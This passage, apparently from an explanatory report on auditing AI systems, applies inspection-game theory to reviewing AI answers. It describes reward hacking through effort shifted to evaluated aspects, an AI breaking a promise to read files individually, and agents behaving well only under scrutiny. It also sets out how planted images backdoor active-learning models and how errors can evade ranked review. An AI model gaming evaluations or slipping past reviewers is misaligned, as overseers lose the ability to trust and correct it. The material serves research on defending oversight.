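Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality. If w is the true importance of an aspect, r its reward in the evaluation and λ the extent to which evaluation drives behaviour, the system acts as if the aspect's weight were

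λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

Suppose two aspects are equally important, the evaluation covers only one, w and r are 1, and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 1 for the evaluated aspect and 0.5 for the other. If quality is the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated aspect and 20% into the other, although an even split would be best. For the service, the neglected aspect could be whether an answer overstates the scope of a finding, which Park and colleagues' priority queue never checked.

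Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 40 tools create at least 820. An evaluation that checks three aspects per tool would therefore cover at most 55% of the aspects with 10 tools and 15% with 40. This may be too pessimistic, since one check of the final result can cover many interactions at once. Their model also leaves out the possibility that training on the aspects people check improves the ones they don't.

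People cannot detect some faults even in the answers they read. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), an AI system promises to read each file individually, then either does so or loads them all in one batch. Nine raters could not reliably tell which it had done from its text alone. Training on such raters' approval does little to make the system keep its promise, but reviewers could check whether it had by reading a log of its actions.

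### Data planted to attract labels

When people label the cases a model is most uncertain about, outsiders can influence which cases they label. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer.

Researchers added a faint wave pattern to a few photographs from one category. They then tried many small changes to each photograph, such as blurring or brightening it, and kept the versions that made the model least certain. People labelled these photographs correctly, but the model learned to associate the pattern with the category, so it could later misclassify any image that contained the pattern.

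The planted images made up 0.5% of the unlabelled pool, and the model could request labels for 10% of the pool. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories:

| How the model chose images to label | Planted images chosen, without tuning | Planted images chosen, after tuning | Attack success after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
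| Smallest gap between the top two categories | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in the top category | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The attack needs access to the model's parameters. When the researchers tuned the images on a different model, the attack worked about as well as it did under random selection, because two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about labels for language models.

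An attacker may want to waste people's labels. Miller, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) on a model learning to tell handwritten fives from sixes. Before each label, the attacker added an artificial image that the model was highly uncertain about but would learn little from. Uncertainty sampling, which had been the best of the selection rules without an attack, chose the attacker's image every time and became the worst.

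### Organisations that manage their statistics

Suppose the service's managers have a target that fewer than 10% of reviewed answers should need correction. With the ranked queue, reviewers correct 24 of the 100 answers they read. The managers could meet the target by having reviewers read 100 random answers instead, of which they would correct about 4, but exposure would rise from 52% to 92%. The opposite target, more corrections per hour, would encourage reviewers to choose faults that are quick to fix over serious ones.

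Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, cite similar cases outside AI. When Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenues, the firms reported higher costs and kept their total tax about the same. A scheme to penalise absent nurses was effective at first, but health officials undermined it and it became useless within 18 months.

### When every error slips below the cutoff

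In the worst case for the running example, all 50 wrong answers score too low to reach the top 100. Reviewers still check 100 answers but find no faults, so the managers might conclude that the model has improved.

Reviewers can use a random reserve to tell improvement from failure. With 20 random checks a day among the 900 unread answers, they would find about 33 wrong answers in 600 checks over 30 days, compared with about 13 when the ranking worked. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a large rise. Reviewers who caught only 60% of the wrong answers would still see a rise, from about 8 to about 20.

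The reserve shows that the rule has failed, and the errors reviewers find through it can help train a better risk score. But nearly 1,500 wrong answers would still reach users during those 30 days.

### Why inspections should be random

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can check only a fixed number of items or events, when the other side may have tampered with them to hide a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later uses of such models in auditing and environmental monitoring.

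von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for Dresher's game. In the smallest interesting case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other side can break the rules once and can see whether the inspector has come. Any fixed schedule fails, because the violator simply picks the other day.

Suppose a violator gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 by getting caught. The inspector should come on the first day with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the second. A violation on the first day then gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. A violator who waits, and acts only if the inspector has already come, also gains 1/3 on average. Any other probability would make one of the two days better for the violator.

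The inspector's best schedule depends only on how many days and inspections remain, so the inspector can follow it without knowing whether an earlier violation went unnoticed. A service with unread answers also doesn't know whether it has missed a violation.

Inspectors can do even better by committing to the random schedule. In von Stengel's model, the other side then obeys the rules while inspections remain. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) gives the example of a police chief for whom light inspection looks best on any given day. If the chief always chooses it, drivers always speed. The chief does better by committing to heavy inspection 20% of the time. A service can likewise publish the probability of a check, provided it keeps each day's selection secret.

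Later models include more of the choices auditors face. In *Audit Games* (2013), the auditor also decides how severely to punish, and harsher punishment leaves the auditor worse off. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds inspectors who can each check only certain targets, much as a reviewer may lack the expertise to check some answers.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study false claims for benefits or credit. Suppose an honest claim pays 1, a false one pays 2, and the penalty for a false claim that is audited is 4. If p is the chance of an audit, lying pays 2 − 4p on average, so people will be honest if p is above 25%. Das and colleagues also find that, under certain assumptions, adjusting audit rates to the pattern of claims has no advantage over fixing them in advance. One assumption is that no single claimant can noticeably change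 the pattern.

### How much inspection it takes to deter people

Let g be the gain from an undetected violation, L the penalty for a detected one, π the chance of inspection and s the catch rate. The chance of detection is πs, so the average gain from a violation is

(1 − πs) × g − πs × L

This is negative, and the violation is not worthwhile, when

πs > g / (g + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control. If g is 1 and L is 9, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. Reviewers who catch 80% of faults would need to inspect more than 12.5% of cases. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would need to inspect about 74%. At a catch rate of 5%, inspecting every case would not be enough.

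The service cannot meet the condition for all 1,000 answers. If all 100 of its reviews were random and caught 80% of the faults in the answers they checked, the chance of detection would be 8%, so the penalty would have to be more than 11.5 times the gain. Someone who can get an answer below the cutoff faces only the random reserve, which checks 20 of 900 answers. The chance of detection is then 1.8%, so the penalty would have to be more than 55 times the gain. A reserve large enough to measure errors can therefore be far too small to deter people from causing them.

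Deterrence is easier when a violation lasts through several audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of detecting a given deficiency in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. The paper recommends aiming audits at the controls most likely to be deficient. But an organisation that can predict the auditor's choices can neglect the other controls, so every control needs some chance of inspection.

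Random checks also have to be hard to spot in advance. Avenhaus analyses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the inspection rate roughly matched the theory, but the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Can penalties deter a trained model?

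There is a good case that penalties can't influence a model already in use. If its weights are fixed, a reviewer's rejection of an answer doesn't change how it behaves, so it will keep making the same kind of mistake at the same rate. Penalties can still influence the people who use the model and the company that trains it.

During training, however, a penalty changes the model. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentive" in this limited sense, to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. They do not assume that the model thinks about rewards. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to check. Training favours good answers when

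chance of an audit × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

where r_A is the solver's reward when no audit finds a fault, r_M is its reward when one does, and Ω is the extra reward it gets for a persuasive wrong answer. If Ω is 1 and r_A − r_M is 10, the chance of an audit must exceed 10%, as in the example with people.

A harsher penalty may not improve the solver if the auditor is also learning. As wrong answers become rarer, auditing brings the auditor less reward, so it audits less, and the solver's behaviour can worsen again. At the point where neither side gains by changing, the share of good answers is

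(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

With values of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the share is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The solver's penalty, r_A − r_M, does not appear in the formula, so doubling it would halve the audit rate but leave the share at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both models' rewards during training. On programming problems, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and an AI auditor, so the result does not show how well human reviewers could do the same.

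Deterrence therefore makes sense for a model in training, but training discourages only the faults the auditor detects. If reviewers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and the developer trains on their decisions, most of those commands will count as good examples.

### Protections with some experimental support

The strongest evidence for unpredictable checks comes from randomised trials with people. Chile bans the sale of hake, a fish, each September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly varied how inspectors visited street markets, and sent people posing as shoppers to see whether vendors still sold the fish.

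| Inspection schedule | Change in vendors selling hake | Significantly different from no inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 percentage points | No |
| Unpredictable | −19 percentage points | Yes |
| Twice a week | −7 percentage points | No |
| Once a week | −16 percentage points | Not at the usual 5% level |

Unpredictable visits worked significantly better than predictable ones, although their effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 38 points. The difference between weekly and twice-weekly visits could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned from frequent visits how to evade inspectors. By the end of the month, vendors at nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid the fish or claimed it had been frozen before the ban.

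Inspections also reduced visible sales more than total sales, so measuring only the sales inspectors could see would have overstated the effect of inspections. An information campaign for shoppers reduced total sales by about as much as inspections did, without leading vendors to hide fish. The AI equivalent might be to help users recognise and report wrong answers, since their reports don't depend on the priority rule.

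Rotating checks had a similar advantage in a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that moving checkpoints among three locations reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed at the best location had no significant effect, because drivers learned to avoid them.

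The trial also supports checking places that seem safe. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) estimates that half of the checks should be on roads that previously had less crime. The service shouldn't simply copy that figure, because it comes from a model of drivers who could change their route. If errors stay in the same places, making a large share of checks random means the service corrects fewer of them. A large random share makes more sense where people can quickly learn to avoid review.

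Miller and colleagues tested active learning that switched at random between two selection rules, one that requests the label with the highest expected benefit and one that uses uncertainty sampling. A mixture that used expected benefit 75% of the time learned quickly and steadily under attack, and the mixtures reduced performance only slightly when there was no attack. Purely random selection also resisted the attack but learned less well without one. These were small tests with ten trials each. Zhi and colleagues propose mixing rules to defend against their backdoor attack but did not test this defense.

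There is less evidence for random checks on AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues for them because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. In a simulation of AI agents with an incentive to mislead, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found that a few random spot checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits. The paper attributes this to deterrence, but the agents' reports also went through cautious validation, which may explain part of the result.

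### Protections that rest mainly on argument

Keeping the priority rule secret makes it harder for people to aim for a low score. Zhi and colleagues' attack failed without access to the right model, which is evidence that secrecy can help. However, *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people will still try to manipulate a rule they cannot see. They can also learn about it by submitting many cases and watching which ones go to review.

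Keeping a rule secret can also hurt honest users. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows in theory that revealing part of a rule can make decisions more accurate, because it can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. Secrecy also doesn't stop training from moving a model's errors, since training responds to rewards whether or not the model has been given the rule.

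A stronger protection is to base the score on things the reviewed system cannot easily change. A service could use the size of a payment, the type of request or a comparison with an outside database, and give less weight to how confident an answer sounds. Ideally, the only way to lower a score would be to improve the answer. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) provides a way to analyze this in terms of what people would change in response to a rule and what those changes would cause.

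The drawback is that the score may have to ignore useful information, such as the job ownership records that Anthropic's automatic check could not look up. Telltale phrases in Park and colleagues' test answers were also useful to their priority queue, but a system could learn to avoid them.

Developers can also keep the risk score out of training, so that the model gets no reward for lowering it. Goodhart's law supports doing this, although training on the score could help the model avoid real errors. The score can still influence training indirectly if the developer trains only on corrections from the ranked queue. Adding corrections from the random reserve would cover errors that the score misses, but only slowly, because random checks find few errors.
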